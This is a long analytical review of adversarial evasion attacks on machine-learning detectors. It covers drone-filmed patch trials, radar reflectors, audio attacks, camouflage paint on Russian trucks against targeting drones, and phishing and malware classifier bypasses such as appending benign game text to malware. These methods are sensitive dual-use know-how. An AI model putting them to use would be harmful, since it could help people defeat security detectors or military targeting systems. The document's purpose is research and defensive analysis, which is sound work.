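A drone may film a vehicle from any direction and height, whereas a car's camera films a road sign at close range along a predictable path. RAND researchers filmed a Jeep Wrangler from a drone as it drove around a property in the Californian desert, with computed patches attached to it or lying along its route. Zhang and colleagues describe the trial, and Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give a more technical account of what appears to be the same trial in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. The two accounts differ on the main result.

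Both describe attacks on object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and label them. Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. The researchers trained separate versions of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on satellite images, pictures taken from aircraft, and drone photographs of a Humvee. They then digitally pasted patches into test images. The table gives each version's average precision and average recall with the larger of the two patch sizes. The random patch shows how much damage comes from covering part of the picture alone.

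| Training images | No patch: precision / recall | Random patch | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.02 / 0.03 |
| Aircraft | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| Drone (Humvee) | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.73 |

Zhang and colleagues write that the digital attacks reduced detection rates to nearly zero for all three detectors. This is correct for average precision, the measure they used, but the Humvee detector still found almost as many vehicles as before. Its precision collapsed because the patch produced many false boxes. This would help an opponent who wants to overwhelm analysts with false alarms, but not one who wants to hide a vehicle. The satellite detector already had very low precision before the attack. Only the detector trained on images taken from aircraft worked reasonably well before the attack and found almost nothing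 during it.

Outdoors, according to Zhang and colleagues, the patches kept the detectors from locating the Jeep correctly until the drone rose above roughly 100 ft, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Hartnett and colleagues report finding no frame in which a patch worked as intended. In their example frames, the roof patch produced no false boxes and the detector still found the Jeep. The two groups probably applied different standards. In the examples that Zhang and colleagues show from 100 ft, the detectors marked the Jeep as two objects instead of one, which is an error in locating the Jeep but does not hide it. Even at lower heights, the patches did not make the Jeep disappear.

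Hartnett and colleagues checked whether they had made a mistake. The printed patches produced false detections when photographed close up with a phone, so printing had not ruined them. Patches pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked, which ruled out the desert background as the cause. The remaining explanation was the filming conditions, above all the size of the patch in the picture. In one digital example, shrinking either the patch or the background to 89.5% of its size removed the effect completely.

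The outdoor trial changed the patch's size far more. Each pixel in the satellite images covers 30 cm of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide would cover a 48-metre square. The researchers printed it 4 ft wide, about forty times smaller. The drone also recorded it with very few pixels. For a camera with a 70-degree horizontal field of view and 1,920 pixels per row, a 4 ft patch directly below would be about 55 pixels wide from 100 ft and 14 pixels wide from 400 ft, the height of most of the footage. Few details of a pattern that was originally 160 or 320 pixels wide can survive that reduction.

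The attacks in this trial were not very strong. The researchers optimised only one patch over simulated changes in size, from half to double, and this did not help. They used no simulated views for the others, so the trial provides little evidence about how well expectation over transformation works from the air. They tried only one attack method, trained each detector for between one and eight hours on a graphics processor, and judged much of the outdoor footage by eye. They conjecture that patches would still fail under a wide range of conditions even with far greater resources. Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain* that their team at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory has designed semitransparent patches that can overcome limitations of scale. If the design works outdoors, it weakens RAND's main objection.

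Zhang and colleagues also estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at realistic surveillance distances, which would make it useless for protecting a moving vehicle. This is roughly right for the drone's lens, since a 4 ft patch seen from 100 ft looks as large as a 1,000 ft patch seen from 25,000 ft. But a surveillance aircraft at that height would use a longer lens, which enlarges the vehicle and the patch alike. If the image is detailed enough for a detector to recognise a Jeep, a patch a quarter as long as the Jeep spans a quarter as many pixels. The attacker is limited by the number of pixels on the patch, and the trial did not establish how few are enough.

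A patch that works at one size will probably fail at another, so Zhang and colleagues recommend defending against patches by running detectors on the same image at several sizes and combining the results. An attacker who knew of this defence would optimise the patch for all those sizes together. This is harder, and nobody in this trial attempted it against such a defence.

### Would a hidden vehicle show itself every 3.3 seconds?

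Zhang and colleagues add that even an attack with a 99% success rate would not hide a moving vehicle. The attack would fail in one frame out of a hundred, so at 30 frames per second the detector would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average. They state in a note that they assume errors in different frames are uncorrelated.

Under that assumption, the vehicle has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of staying hidden for ten seconds, or 300 frames. Its chance of staying hidden for a full minute is about one in 70 million.

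But consecutive frames of a video are nearly identical, so an attack that works in one will usually work in the next. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, a 2024 study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf trained their vehicle detector on only every 15th frame because neighbouring frames added no new information. If the attack succeeds or fails for 15 frames at a time, the detector still detects the vehicle in 1% of frames, but the average wait for a detection rises from 3.3 to 50 seconds. If each failure lasts three seconds, for example because of a patch of glare, the average wait is about five minutes.

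Failures may also depend on the view. In the road-sign measurements, RP2 failed mostly at particular distances. If a patch failed only at one camera angle, a vehicle never seen from that angle would stay hidden, while one continuously seen from it would always be visible. The 3.3 seconds are therefore close to the shortest average wait possible with a 1% failure rate.

A single detection may not be enough for the defender either. A vehicle travelling at 40 mph moves about 60 metres between sightings 3.3 seconds apart. Zhang and colleagues say that a clever algorithm could still build an accurate track from such sightings, but it would have to link them correctly and separate them from false alarms, which were common in the desert footage. This does not help the patches in RAND's trial, whose success rate was far below 99%. Against a better attack, the defender would need to measure how long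 detection failures last as well as how often they occur.

### Miniature vehicles and recorded footage

Because full-size military vehicles are hard to obtain, Yu and Chopra used a smartphone to photograph 1/35-scale plastic models of an M2 Bradley infantry fighting vehicle and an M1064 mortar carrier. They trained image classifiers on the photographs and tested how altering the miniatures' appearance affected classification. They report that physical changes degraded performance, but their summary gives no accuracy figures. Miniatures make it easy to test many changes and angles. A miniature photographed from one metre away appears the same size as a real vehicle 35 metres away, but the photograph lacks the dust, haze and movement that a camera would face at that distance.

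Van Lier and colleagues used footage of real vehicles but added the attack digitally. The recordings show nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank and a pickup truck, driving in circles at distances from 1,000 to 4,500 metres. Some come from an ordinary camera and others from a mid-wave infrared camera that recorded by day and by night. The researchers computed one perturbation to add to every frame, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, so that the YOLOv3 detector would find no vehicles.

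A perturbation computed only on daytime infrared footage from 1,500 metres reduced the detector's mean average precision from 0.55 to 0.07 at the other distances. The reduction averaged 88.6% and ranged from 78% to 100% across distances. The paper's abstract gives a median reduction of more than 95%, but the median of these figures is about 90%. Random noise with the same budget reduced precision by less than 1%. At 4,500 metres, the detector scored only 0.10 even without an attack.

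This result differs from the desert trial, where a small change in size made the attack fail, because Van Lier and colleagues overlaid the perturbation on the whole frame after the camera had recorded it. The vehicle shrank with distance, but the perturbation stayed the same size. An attacker would need access to the camera or its data stream to do this. The study shows how dangerous such an intruder could be, but does not test whether a pattern painted or printed on a vehicle would work.

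The researchers also computed perturbations on two vehicles and tested them on the other seven, using a separate detector for each kind of footage. The table shows the average fall in precision when they used each perturbation on its own kind of footage and on the others.

| Computed for | Infrared, day | Infrared, night | Visible light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | 97% | 39% | 29% |
| Infrared, night | 42% | 87% | 18% |
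| Visible light | 7% | 2% | 75% |

Van Lier and colleagues conclude that the attack no longer succeeds when the camera changes. However, the detector changed whenever the footage did, so the table does not show how much of the drop in success came from the new sensor and how much from the attacker not knowing the new model. Either way, the attack fails for an intruder with the wrong perturbation. The researchers also note that their perturbation contains finer detail than camera optics normally produce, which a defender could look for by checking the image's frequencies or whether its compressed file is unusually large.

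Some work assumes the effect of adversarial patterns instead of measuring it. In *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field*, Chen used a commercial wargame to simulate an air attack on an airfield. He represented adversarial patterns on the target by lowering a detection coefficient from 1 to a random value between 0.1 and 0.9. The attackers then took 358 seconds to detect the target instead of one, lost four aircraft instead of none, and failed. This shows what might happen if adversarial patterns worked that well, but the desert trial gives reason to doubt that they would.

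### Radar

Synthetic aperture radar builds a detailed image of the ground from radar pulses that an aircraft or satellite sends along its path. It works at night and through vegetation, and smooth metal surfaces appear bright. Paint that changes how a vehicle looks to a camera has no effect on the radar image, so an attacker has to change what the radar receives, by reflecting its pulses or transmitting false ones.

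RAND's researchers simulated corner reflectors, objects with three metal faces that send a pulse straight back to the radar. A reflector 1 ft wide can appear as bright as an object with a radar cross section of 500 square metres. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector to find and identify ten types of military vehicle in composite radar scenes. They then calculated a corner reflector's reflection and added it to the images digitally, without using a radar or a physical reflector.

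The detector's mean average precision fell from 57% on the original scenes to 32% with a reflector at the centre of each vehicle. Reflectors at random places in the scene had no effect. The researchers tried every position for three reflectors on a few images, and the reflectors did the most damage when they were close together near one vehicle. After the team retrained the detector on images with centred reflectors, its score on such images rose to 56%.

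The detector's recovery after retraining shows that the reflectors had not destroyed the information about the vehicles. The retrained detector is not necessarily robust in general, because Zhang and colleagues report the new score for the same kind of reflector in the same position. An opponent who knew about the retraining could change the number, size or placement of the reflectors. A corner reflector's radar cross section grows with the fourth power of its width, so doubling the width makes the cross section sixteen times as large. The researchers expect that large enough reflectors could obscure a scene completely.

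Reflectors can give away someone trying to hide, because they appear as bright spots that simple software can find and that may prompt the defender to send a camera or ask a person to look. Transmitters that feed false signals to the radar could fool both human analysts and models, so Zhang and colleagues see little reason for an opponent who has them to use noise that fools only a model. All the successful adversarial attacks they knew of on radar image classifiers were digital.

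### Voices

Zhang and colleagues also tested a speaker identification system on Mandarin voice clips from 100 people. They compared a computed attack with three crude changes to the signal. The table gives the share of clips for which the system named the right speaker.

| Change to the recording | Correct speaker |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed attack (Carlini and Wagner) | 70% |
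| Added static | 56% |
| Reduced sampling rate | 32% |

A digital recording's sampling rate is the number of measurements it contains per second. Cutting this rate by 10% significantly reduced accuracy, although listeners would not notice the difference. Simple methods like this reduced accuracy far more than the sophisticated attack did, and they required no knowledge of the model.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because RAND's researchers computed the audio attack against speech-to-text software, the target Carlini and Wagner designed it for, and then measured its effect on a speaker-identification model. The 70% figure therefore reflects how well the attack transfers, and an attack computed against the speaker-identification model itself might do much better. The researchers confirmed that the method could reach a 100% success rate against its intended target. In one example, they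 made a recording of "we plan on retreating" that sounded unchanged to a listener but that the software transcribed as "continue forward". The attack took about a minute of computing for each second of speech.

Altered audio sent through a room or over a radio link faces the same difficulty as a printed patch. When the researchers played altered recordings into a microphone and sent them by radio, the attack failed because of the noise. But static also kept the transcription software from working on unaltered recordings, so the test is better evidence about the software than about the attack. Zhang and colleagues cite a newer method, FAKEBOB, that needs only the model's answers to queries and succeeded in 70% to 100% of tests over the air. Such experiments usually place the loudspeaker next to the microphone in a quiet room.

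The crude changes are easier to detect and correct. In plots of measurements of the recordings, those with static, lower volume or a reduced sampling rate formed clearly separate groups, while the computed attack was much harder to distinguish from normal speech. A defender could also train the model on many sampling rates, or convert every recording to the lowest rate first. So an attacker's best choice depends on whether the defender has prepared for the crude changes.

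### Combining sensors

A physical attack designed for one kind of sensor, such as a printed patch for cameras or a reflector for radar, generally does not fool other kinds. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend sensor fusion, which combines the results from several kinds of sensor, though the benefit depends on the rule for combining them.

Suppose a camera, a radar and a radio receiver each independently detect a target 90% of the time, and the system reports a target when at least two of them detect it. The system's detection rate is then 97%. If an attack lowers the camera's rate to 5%, the system's rate falls to 82%. If the attack also lowers the radar's rate to 5%, the system's rate falls to 9%.

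A system that reports a target when any one sensor detects it would still find the target 91% of the time with both of those sensors under attack, but it would also raise more false alarms. If each sensor raises a false alarm in 2% of empty scenes, the majority rule raises one in about 0.1% of them and the any-sensor rule in almost 6%. All these figures assume that the sensors fail independently, but an unusual object may cause several to fail at once.

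Zhang and colleagues use an accident that involved no attacker to illustrate how fusion can fail. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system changed its classification of her at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each time, it treated her as a new object and discarded the record of her movement. When it classified her as "other", it assumed she was standing still. By the time it recognised her correctly, it had too little history to predict that she would cross the car's path.

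From the investigators' timeline, Zhang and colleagues infer that the system trusted individual sensors one after another instead of combining their data. A majority vote might not have helped, because two of the three sensors failed to identify the pedestrian correctly. They recommend that a system keep a running model of the objects around it and match each new detection to an existing object, regardless of the detection's label. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and the investigators reported that the new version would have prevented the collision.

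The accident also suggests that an attacker might be able to make a system like this one fail by making an object's label change from moment to moment, without hiding the object. This is easier than causing a consistent wrong answer. An evaluation that counts only missed objects would not measure this failure.

The cars that stored road signs in memory were harder to blind, but a single false detection would also stay in memory until the car had passed the spot. Similarly, a surveillance system that stores every sighting from any sensor is hard to hide from, but an opponent can easily fill it with decoys. RAND's study covered only attempts to hide and left deception for later work, so its trials do not show how well sensor fusion works against an opponent who wants to be seen in the wrong place.

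## Attacks seen on deployed systems and in war

Researchers who test an attack choose the model, the distance and often the weather, while real attackers usually know much less about the system they face. Journalists and security companies have mostly documented simple methods, such as paint on a truck, a blurred logo on a web page or harmless text added to a malicious file.

### Striped trucks in Ukraine

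In late May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks covered in bold white patterns began to appear on social media. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two designs on heavy Ural and KAMAZ trucks, one with broad, mostly straight stripes and one with swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both cover most of the vehicle, including the wheels and tyres.

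Ukraine was attacking Russian supply vehicles up to 200 km behind the front at the time, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. The monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 such strikes in May, according to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, which cites the British newspaper The Telegraph. One of the drones used is the Hornet, a US-made polystyrene aircraft that reportedly costs $6,000. Its software can flag possible targets in the camera image. An operator reportedly selects one, and the drone then dives at it without further control.

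The link between the paint and these drones is an inference. Lenta.ru's *Грузовики ВС России защитили «зеброй» от дронов* (2026) takes the explanation from a Telegram channel, not from the Russian defence ministry. Other Russian bloggers gave the same explanation. James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare expert at Cornell University, considered it almost certainly right in a France 24 report, republished by Modern Ghana as *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026).

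Several Russian bloggers doubted that the paint would work. One channel joked that it could help only if the trucks drove among a herd of zebras, according to iDNES.cz's *Rusové nasadili na frontě „zebrovozy“. Věří, že kamufláž je ochrání před drony*. On 3 June, Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said the paint would not stop his side from burning the trucks. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) quotes no figures from him to support this, and a commander has good reason to tell the enemy that a countermeasure is useless.

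Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, told RFE/RL that Russia was continuously testing new camouflage and Ukraine was continuously adapting, but would not discuss specifics. It later told The Economist that Ukraine was adapting faster. In the same article, which Infobae published in Spanish, The Economist also reported that some Russian drones now carry similar patterns, presumably to make them harder for Ukrainian interceptor drones to identify.

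Hornets were still attacking convoys in the autumn. In October, *Бензовоз снял бой огневой группы с украинским дроном "Марсианин"* (2026), in the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, described a video of one diving at the lead vehicle of a fuel convoy and exploding in the air, and credited the gunners guarding the convoy. Later in the year, *«Звезда» показала сбитый Hornet, ВСУ атакуют такими мирный транспорт* (2026), from the Russian military television channel Zvezda, showed another Hornet that a gun crew had brought down. These reports show that Russian units were still relying on guns to protect road traffic from this drone, but they are no evidence about the paint either way.

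### Paint that nobody computed

To compute an adversarial patch for these trucks, Russian engineers would need the drone's model, a captured drone to test patterns on, or a good substitute. None of the reports describes such work. The soldiers used at least two quite different designs, and iDNES.cz calls the painting amateurish. White paint over dark green can also change a pixel value by well over 100 levels, compared with the 8 levels allowed in a typical digital test.

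Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution". Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy said that a model learns to associate colours, patterns and textures with labels. Dark green paint and the "Z" that Russian forces put on their vehicles would be obvious cues for a detector of Russian trucks. The stripes hide or break up these cues and add others that the model has never seen on a truck. If the soldiers did this to mislead a model, it is still an evasion attack, though it relies on a gap in the training data rather than on a calculation.

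The paint would work by lowering the detector's confidence score, the number between 0 and 1 that it gives to each possible object. The software usually ignores objects below a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and stripes lower a truck's score from 0.9 to 0.4. The drone would then ignore the truck. Its developers could lower the threshold to 0.35, but the drone would also flag other things that look slightly like military trucks, including civilian trucks.

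The stripes are large and simple, so they remain visible from farther away than the finely detailed patches that failed in RAND's desert trial. A stripe half a metre wide is visible at any distance from which a camera can resolve the shape of a truck. But visible stripes do not necessarily cause an error. In RAND's digital tests, random patches impaired one detector and hardly affected another. The effect of an uncomputed pattern therefore depends on the detector, and the Hornet's detector is secret.

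It also matters which part of the attack the paint is supposed to disrupt. Newdick thinks it is meant to prevent detection while the drone searches for targets. Some Russian bloggers instead expected it to interfere with the final dive, when the drone follows a target the operator has already chosen. A simple tracker does this by storing a small image of the target and looking for the best match in each new frame, so it does not need to classify the target as a truck. A channel quoted by iDNES.cz doubts that black and white stripes would confuse such a tracker against soil and vegetation, and their high contrast with the background may even make the match easier.

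### Retraining, thermal cameras and operators

Developers can retrain a detector once they have pictures of the new pattern. Humphreys estimates that this would take thousands of images of painted vehicles, and the Russians could then change the paint, forcing developers to retrain again. Repainting a truck is cheaper than retraining, testing and distributing a model. However, Newdick points out that developers can do much of the training in a digital environment. They could add many artificial patterns to the photographs they already have, which might prepare the detector for designs that nobody has painted yet. He says it is unclear how hard it would be to cover an unlimited variety of patterns.

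The paint should work best while it is rare. Once striped trucks are common enough, they will begin to appear in the training data, according to The Economist. A drone could even be trained to detect the stripes because, as Newdick observes, nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian institute Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that a model trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building.

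De Cubber describes a related problem. A developer who trains a detector on military buses does not want it to recognise school buses. Limiting the detector more narrowly to the usual appearance of military vehicles makes civilians safer, but it also makes it easier for soldiers to hide a military vehicle from the detector by repainting it. A detector that identifies trucks of any colour would be harder to fool with paint, but something else would have to distinguish military trucks from civilian ones.

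Thermal cameras detect heat from a vehicle's engine and body, so a visual pattern may not show up in their images. Marijan expects the paint to offer very little protection from a drone that relies mainly on such a camera. Fast Company (2026) goes further and calls a painted truck thermally identical to any other. But Nick Reynolds, a land warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, says the protection also depends on how the drone combines its sensors and whether the paint reduces the vehicle's heat signature.

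Human operators limit the paint's effect too. Brave1 told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike. Someone watching the video can recognise the truck at once, and the white stripes make it easier to spot than plain green would. The Ukrainian publication Defense Express, cited in UNIAN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати техніку "під зебру"*, therefore expects the stripes to have at most a psychological effect on an operator.

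This argument holds only if the operator is looking at the truck. RFE/RL notes that the Hornet's design could allow one person to oversee several drones. That person might look closely only at what the software flags and never notice a truck that it misses. Human approval prevents wrong strikes better than it prevents missed targets. The paint would therefore become more useful as each operator handles more drones, unless the detector had been retrained.

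### Why nobody can say whether it works

No public figure shows how the paint affects a truck's chances of survival. Tochnyi's count does not separate painted trucks from plain ones, and the first photographs of painted trucks appeared only at the end of the month it covers. Even with separate counts, an analyst would need to know how many trucks of each kind were on the road, and how many of those the drones passed without attacking, to calculate a rate. The Russian army would know the first number, and the Ukrainian army might be able to estimate the second from its recordings.

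Even with honest records from both sides, there could be too few strikes on painted trucks to show whether the paint works. Suppose that 5% of trucks carry the paint and that it halves their risk of being hit. Of 130 strikes, about three would then hit painted trucks, compared with six or seven if the paint had no effect. But even if it had no effect, three or fewer strikes would hit painted trucks about 11% of the time by chance, so an analyst who found only three could not confidently credit the paint.

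The British Admiralty faced the same question during the First World War. In 1917 the artist Norman Wilkinson proposed painting ships in contrasting geometric shapes, which became known as dazzle camouflage. It was meant to make submarine crews misjudge a ship's course and distance when aiming a torpedo, not to hide the ship or make it look like something else. The mechanism therefore differs from that of the striped trucks, but the difficulty of measuring the result is similar. Fast Company reports these figures from the Admiralty's analysis of 1918:

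| Measure | Dazzle-painted ships | Other ships |
|---|---|---|
| Sailings in which the ship came under attack | 1.47% | 1.12% |
| Ships that sank, out of those hit by torpedoes | 43% | 54% |
| Ships struck amidships, out of those hit | 41% | 52% |

The painted ships were attacked more often but were less likely to sink when a torpedo hit them. To compare the overall risk of sinking, the Admiralty would also have needed the share of attacks that hit. If this share was the same for both groups, multiplying the first two rows gives a relative risk of 0.63 for painted ships and 0.60 for the others, so the painted ships did slightly worse. If the paint reduced hits by a tenth, the painted ships' figure would fall to 0.57, slightly better than the others. Painted ships may also have differed in size, speed or route, which could explain any of the three gaps.

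Between March and November 1918, submarines and other causes sank 78 unpainted US merchant ships of over 2,500 tons and 18 painted ones. The painted ships were 19% of those lost, so the paint appears to have helped only if more than 19% of such ships at sea were painted. Fast Company calls this a cleaner signal than the British one, but it isn't without the number of painted and unpainted ships at sea.

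### Phishing pages that got past a detector

Phishing pages imitate the website of a bank or another company to steal passwords. A detector can recognise such a page by its logo and layout and check whether the address belongs to the real company. To evade the detector, a phisher has to make the page look different to the model while keeping it convincing to the victim.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues worked with a security company to examine 100 phishing pages that had evaded its commercial machine-learning detector. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reused the sample and lists some of the methods. Thirteen pages had no visual logo, 12 used a different logo, and three used masking. Others had a blurred logo or an odd pattern in the background. Anderson and Roundy (2023) counted 11 tactics in all in a talk about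 the study, *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?*

A phisher can think of any of these changes without knowing the model. Removing the logo takes away the detector's best clue, and many victims will still trust a familiar layout. A phisher can also publish several versions and keep using the ones that still collect passwords. This is a slow query attack, because the detector has probably missed any page that survives. It requires no mathematics and no direct access to the detector.

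Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any real attacker who computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends this conclusion to software that looks for intrusions in network traffic. It argues that outsiders cannot see such a detector's gradients or easily send it queries, and that they cannot freely change the measurements the detector uses because those measurements depend on each other. This reasonably explains why using gradients would be impractical there, but the paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of real cases and does not search for them independently.

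The phishing sample in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* supports a more limited claim than the title suggests. It shows that crude changes can defeat a commercial detector, but not that computed changes never do. The paper acknowledges that nobody can verify an attacker's strategy without asking the attacker. A blurred logo, for example, might be a deliberate trick or a poor copy. The sample is also small. If 3% of pages that evaded the detector involved computed changes, a random sample of 100 would still contain none about 5% of the time.

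### Malicious files and harmless text

In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber reported that they had bypassed a commercial malware classifier made by Cylance. By studying the product, they found that it was strongly biased towards rating files as harmless if they resembled a certain video game. When they appended text from the game to malicious programs, the classifier rated many of them as harmless, although the text did not change what the programs did. The method resembles the early attacks on spam filters and did not require computing a gradient. The researchers disclosed the weakness publicly, and their work is not evidence that criminals had exploited it.

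A computed attack on a malware classifier must change the file without breaking the program, which may stop working if the wrong byte changes. Image attacks don't have this constraint, because an image remains an image when its pixels change. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a case study of Windows malware, explains that an attacker can use gradients even when a classifier relies on measurements of a file instead of its raw bytes. But the attacker must then be able to build a real file with the desired measurements. Appending text is an easy way to change a file without breaking the program, because the program can ignore the added text.

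Attackers can also automate a search without using gradients. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), researchers attacked a deployed malware detector by using the gradient to choose promising positions and values to change, then trying a number of candidates and keeping the best. They note that a real attacker might instead pick candidates at random and keep the best. The gradient mainly reduces the number of trials needed to find the important positions, which may not matter to someone who can test files freely on a copy of the detector.

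Attacks that don't use gradients are not always crude, because a random search guided by a detector's scores also produces an input computed to cause an error. An investigator who finds only the finished file may be unable to tell whether the attacker used a gradient, a random search or a lucky guess.

### A computed pattern in public

In Berlin in 2026, the artist Simon Weckert demonstrated a pattern computed against a model, but he did not attack a system in use. Police had installed cameras with object recognition at Kottbusser Tor, a busy underground station, and Weckert responded by designing a shirt with blurry green and pink shapes. Koebler (2026) reports in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* that Weckert ran YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, on his own camera. He repeatedly changed the pattern's colours and arrangement and checked the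 model's confidence score for "person". When Koebler held the shirt in front of himself, the box marked "person" disappeared from the screen, and it returned when he took the shirt away.

Weckert could choose the detector and camera position for his demonstration, but he does not know which software the police use. He says he cannot promise that the shirt works against their cameras, and he plans a new pattern for each new version of YOLO. The demonstration confirms that a printed pattern can hide a person from a known model at close range, but not how well the shirt works in a crowd, from a high camera or against a detector its designer has never tested.

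### Evasion that leaves no record

Publicly known cases are a biased sample of evasion attacks and can make sophisticated methods look rarer than they are. An attack that works well may leave nothing to investigate, since the detector raises no alarm and the operator sees nothing unusual. Suppose that 1,000 phishing pages evade a detector, and that 100 of them contain computed changes while the other 900 are crude. If investigators later find half of the crude pages but only 5% of the computed ones, they will have 450 crude pages and five computed ones. Computed pages would make up about 1% of their sample, although the true share was 10%.

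Companies and armies also have reasons not to publish what they know. A security company that describes a successful evasion shows other attackers what to try. Brave1 would help the Russian army choose its next pattern by revealing which painted patterns had caused trouble, and would encourage the army to stop painting them by revealing that none had. Its refusal to discuss specifics therefore doesn't show whether any of the patterns worked.

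Even clear photographs may not show why something was changed. In 2023, satellite images showed car tyres on the wings of parked Russian bombers. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it difficult for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. Moore's remark, which Newdick quotes, describes the tyres' effect on such models but doesn't explain why Russian crews put them there. Newdick nevertheless treats it as confirmation that Russia wanted to confuse missiles and drones that compare sensor images with stored ones. The crews may also have wanted some protection from small explosives, and the photographs would look the same if they did.

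## Why military and security users care: threat analyses, surveys and rules

A wrong label causes harm only when a person or another machine acts on it. How much an evasion attack matters to an army or security service therefore depends on what people do with the model's output and whether anyone checks it first.

### From a wrong label to harm

Chen traces errors through the "kill chain", the sequence in which armed forces find a target, fix its position and identity, track it, decide how to strike it, engage it and assess the result. An altered object can mislead a model only where a sensor observes it, but the error also affects later steps. If a model overlooks a vehicle during the search, nobody sends another sensor to identify it. If a model misidentifies the vehicle, commanders may use the false identity to rank targets or estimate the danger to civilians.

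Chen measures the harm as delay, adding up the time each step takes. In his wargame, he assumed the evasion attack's effect on detection. The attacking side already knew from other intelligence that a target was in the area. Because its software could not recognise the target, it sent an unmanned reconnaissance aircraft to within about 3 nautical miles, and air defences shot the aircraft down. Much of the damage came from the commander's response to the missed detection. Delay is a poor measure of the harm from false identifications, which can make a strike come too early.

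Elie Alhajjar (2022), of the US Military Academy, gives examples of both errors in *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Threat to NATO Missions*. A model might mistake an explosive device for a rock or an enemy fighter jet for a bird, and an autonomous weapon might mistake friendly vehicles for enemy ones. It could also mistake a civilian bus for a military one. If an operator looks closely at every proposed target, this second error may waste a few seconds. If the operator trusts the label, or the image is too small to check, people may die. Lowering a detector's threshold to catch disguised trucks makes the second error more likely.

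False alarms do harm even when analysts reject every one. The RAND study by Zhang and colleagues describes a hypothetical force that uses software to screen its sensor feeds, because people can look at only a small part of them, and analysts then review each detection. Suppose that the software raises 100 alerts a day, that nine are real targets, and that the analysts have time to review only 100. If an opponent's decoys add 400 false alerts and the analysts cannot tell which to open first, they will reach fewer than two of the nine targets on an average day, even though the opponent has hidden none of them.

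Zhang and colleagues note that a flood of false detections from decoys may eventually force users to ignore the system. They would then miss its correct detections too. But decoys also give the defender examples for retraining, which a successful attempt to hide does not.

An error is more dangerous when many machines run the same model. If ten lookouts each miss a vehicle 10% of the time, independently, all ten will miss it once in ten billion cases. If a model also misses it 10% of the time, ten drones that run that model and receive the same image will all miss it 10% of the time. Real drones see a vehicle from different angles, so the rate at which all ten miss it falls somewhere between these two. An opponent who finds a pattern that causes the model to miss a vehicle from most angles can use it against the whole fleet until the developers change the model.

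### Why ordinary test accuracy does not settle the matter

A detector that is right 99% of the time sounds dependable, and against inputs that arrive by chance it may be. An opponent can choose among inputs. If a share p of the candidates makes the model err, and the opponent tests n independent ones, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model has a 1% error rate on an opponent's tests, and the tests are independent, the opponent has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error in 300 tests and an even chance after 69. If the opponent tests in private, on a captured drone or a purchased copy of the software, the defender doesn't see the failed attempts. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% lowers the chance of success in 300 tests to 26%, but the opponent can raise it back to 95% by running about 3,000 tests.

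The calculation assumes that the candidates are independent, which would not be true of 300 shades of the same stripe. It also counts failures in the test, which may not recur in the field. If only one in five recurs, the opponent needs about 1,500 tests for a 95% chance of finding a candidate that works in the field. Those tests would produce about 15 failures, and the opponent would have to try them in the field to learn which ones work there.

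Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call the simplest version of this search the "test set attack". The attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model misclassifies one. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to it, and defences that lower accuracy on clean images make the attack easier. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary model is 99.5% accurate and the most robust one is 93.68% accurate. An attacker who submits random test images has an even chance of finding an error after 139 attempts against the ordinary model, but after only 11 against the robust one.

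Crude changes can shorten the search further. Gilmer and colleagues drew a line at a random angle across images of handwritten digits and tested them on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model, which nobody had yet broken within its L-infinity limit. Without using any knowledge of the model, they found an error in a median of six attempts. When they instead changed only the background pixels, leaving the digits readable, the model misclassified every image.

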